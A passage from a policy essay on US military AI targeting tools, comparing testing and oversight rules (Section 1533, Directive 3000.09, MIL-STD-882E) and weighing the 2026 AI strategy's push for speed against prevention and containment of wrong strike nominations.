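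Section 1533 also sets no minimum standard for performance. It requires the Pentagon to assess major systems and brief Congress, but it doesn't require anyone to withdraw a system that does badly. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it is tied to a sufficiently important information system. Maven would presumably qualify, but a tool that one corps built for its own staff of 200 would not, even though it could nominate the same targets.

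The timetable is slow. The assessment team was due by June 2026, the framework is due by June 2027, and the assessments are due by January 2028. According to Lawfare, the same act also gives Congress more information about autonomous weapons and requires the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI. Those standards could apply to Maven's imagery work, which an intelligence agency runs.

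| Rule | Covers decision support? | Prevention | Containment | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Yes, if the contract calls for it | Design changes, software analysis, testing | Engineered features, warnings, procedures | By contract, and officials may accept the risk |
| Directive 3000.09 | Mainly when it is part of a weapon | Realistic testing | Stopping or asking the operator | Inside the Pentagon, with waivers |
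| JSP 936 | Yes | Reliability, robustness, security | Defined human control | Inside the ministry |
| NATO principles | Yes | Testing for defined uses | Detection and deactivation | Politically |
| Section 1533 | Yes, for major systems | Performance standards, testing, documentation | Not listed | By law, but without a pass mark |

The only rule with the force of statute is also the one that most favours prevention. Containment relies mainly on directives and principles, which an administration can revise quickly.

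### "Speed wins"

On 9 January 2026, three weeks after section 1533 became law, Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for what the administration calls the Department of War. In it, the Department of War (2026) tells its leaders that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define the phrase. AI researchers would take it to mean software that does not quite do what its users intend, but in a memorandum about bureaucracy it could also mean that offices do not yet fully agree with each other.

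The orders are clearer. The department wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring, among the "blockers" to eliminate. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. On its face, its waiver power covers MIL-STD-882E and Directive 3000.09, but not section 1533, whose assessments may not be finished until almost two years after the strategy took effect. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that barriers such as test and evaluation were "now treated as operational risks".

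The strategy covers decision support. One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

There are good reasons to field these tools early. A rival that fields better planning tools first may win battles with them, and records of AI failures will not include the losing side's dead. Some faults also show up only in use. Maven's accuracy improved sharply in little more than a week of trials in the Middle East, which would have been hard to match in a laboratory. Delay can also lead directly to deaths. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls F-16s out of dives, saved 11 pilots in roughly its first six years. At that rate, each extra year of review would have led to about two deaths that nobody would have blamed on the reviewers.

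People who plan by hand also make mistakes. In one of the Air Force's DASH experiments, they got about half of their plans wrong. An official who holds back a more accurate tool until it is nearly perfect accepts a higher error rate in the meantime.

The strategy also helps with containment by requiring programmes to use modular designs, so that another firm can replace a component without the main contractor's help. A corps with such a system could change models much faster if a supplier withdrew or a model began to fail.

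### When early fielding pays

Suppose the corps can start using its software now, while engineers finish testing it, or wait some weeks until they are done. It ends up with the same software either way, so the choice affects only those weeks. In each of them, the untested software would let four wrong strikes through. Waiting is right if four wrong strikes do more harm than a week without the software.

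If the software only sends drones to take another look, the corps should start using it today. Four wasted flights a week do little harm, since the crew sees within minutes that the wood is empty and the drone comes home. If the software nominates buildings as targets, the answer depends heavily on whether the corps is fighting, because a week without the software may lead to many deaths during an enemy offensive but does very little harm in peacetime.

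The strategy blurs this difference by telling officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which gives a quiet week in a headquarters the same value as a week of battle. Its defenders can fairly say that wars start without much notice and that staff need practice with a tool before they depend on it. The war with Iran began seven weeks after Hegseth signed the strategy. But staff can practice without live strikes. The corps could install a new model within 30 days and let it nominate targets for a month while staff continue to work as before, then compare the two lists. Staff would have to do the work twice, but the corps would get most of the learning without anyone firing at a target because of the model's errors.

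The learning argument depends on somebody noticing the errors. At 4 errors a week, the corps makes 104 in six months. Engineers can learn from 52 of them if half are noticed, but from only about five if one in twenty is, and the harm is the same in both cases. Errors in strikes on buildings often go unnoticed. At Minab, the database was wrong for about nine years, through several reviews. That error is a good example of one that more use did not reveal, although nobody has shown that the January strategy contributed to the strike, and the faulty record is far older than the strategy.

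The Auto GCAS case supports starting tests sooner and funding them properly. It doesn't justify skipping them, since the system made 1,670 successful recoveries in testing.

That would be possible even at the strategy's pace. Showing that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 test cases without a failure and about 500 hours of checking. One full-time tester works roughly 170 hours in 30 days, so three testers could finish the checking before each new model goes into use. A second theatre with different terrain would need its own cases and perhaps three more testers. This is a small staff for a department with three million personnel, so speed and testing conflict much less than the word "blocker" implies, provided the department hires the testers.

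The department's measures may cause more trouble than the deadlines. Officials are to track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and its "mission impact", and future funding will depend mainly on the last two. The strategy includes no measure of wrong recommendations, although officials could decide to count them under mission impact. A tool that sends doubtful cases to an analyst might be better than one that answers everything, but it would probably score worse on usage.

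### Where the money goes

In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials of new systems and reports to Congress, to cut its staff from 94 to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year, and Hegseth's memorandum described some of the office's functions as redundant.

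The cut weakens the independent check on trials but does not halve the amount of testing, because the armed services run most trials themselves. A service that wants to field new targeting software has reasons to design an easy test, and an outside office with half the staff has less time to notice. Neither the Pentagon nor Congress appears to have published how many of the remaining staff work on AI.

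Containment has also lost staff, with the civilian-harm teams that review targets reportedly shrinking even more. The United States has therefore cut specialist staff for both prevention and containment, apparently without moving resources from one to the other, while increasing the number of recommendations that need checking.

No armed force appears to publish an AI assurance budget that separates prevention from containment, and American rules make it unlikely that one exists internally. MIL-STD-882E defines a "mitigation measure" as anything that makes an accident rarer or less severe, so a programme's records combine the two. Much of the cost of containment also falls outside the programme. The office that buys the software pays for testing it, but the corps pays the analysts and lawyers who review its output, so human review looks free to the buyer, as the food stores did to the dike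 agency on Ihori and McGuire's island.

The department could estimate roughly how its costs split between prevention and containment without much new work. Programmes that follow the standard already log every hazard, the measures chosen to address it and the risk reduction expected from each measure. Someone would need to label each measure as prevention or containment and add its cost, including reviewers' hours.

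The log would still contain expected reductions instead of actual ones. The House draft that would widen Directive 3000.09 also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* explains that a reportable incident would include an event in which AI "could foreseeably cause unintended harm". Read broadly, that definition covers a wrong nomination that an analyst rejects. The corps in the worked example would then file 16 reports in a normal week, for the 10 errors that reviewers catch and the 6 that the database check stops. Staff might resent the paperwork, but the reports would show how many errors each barrier stopped.
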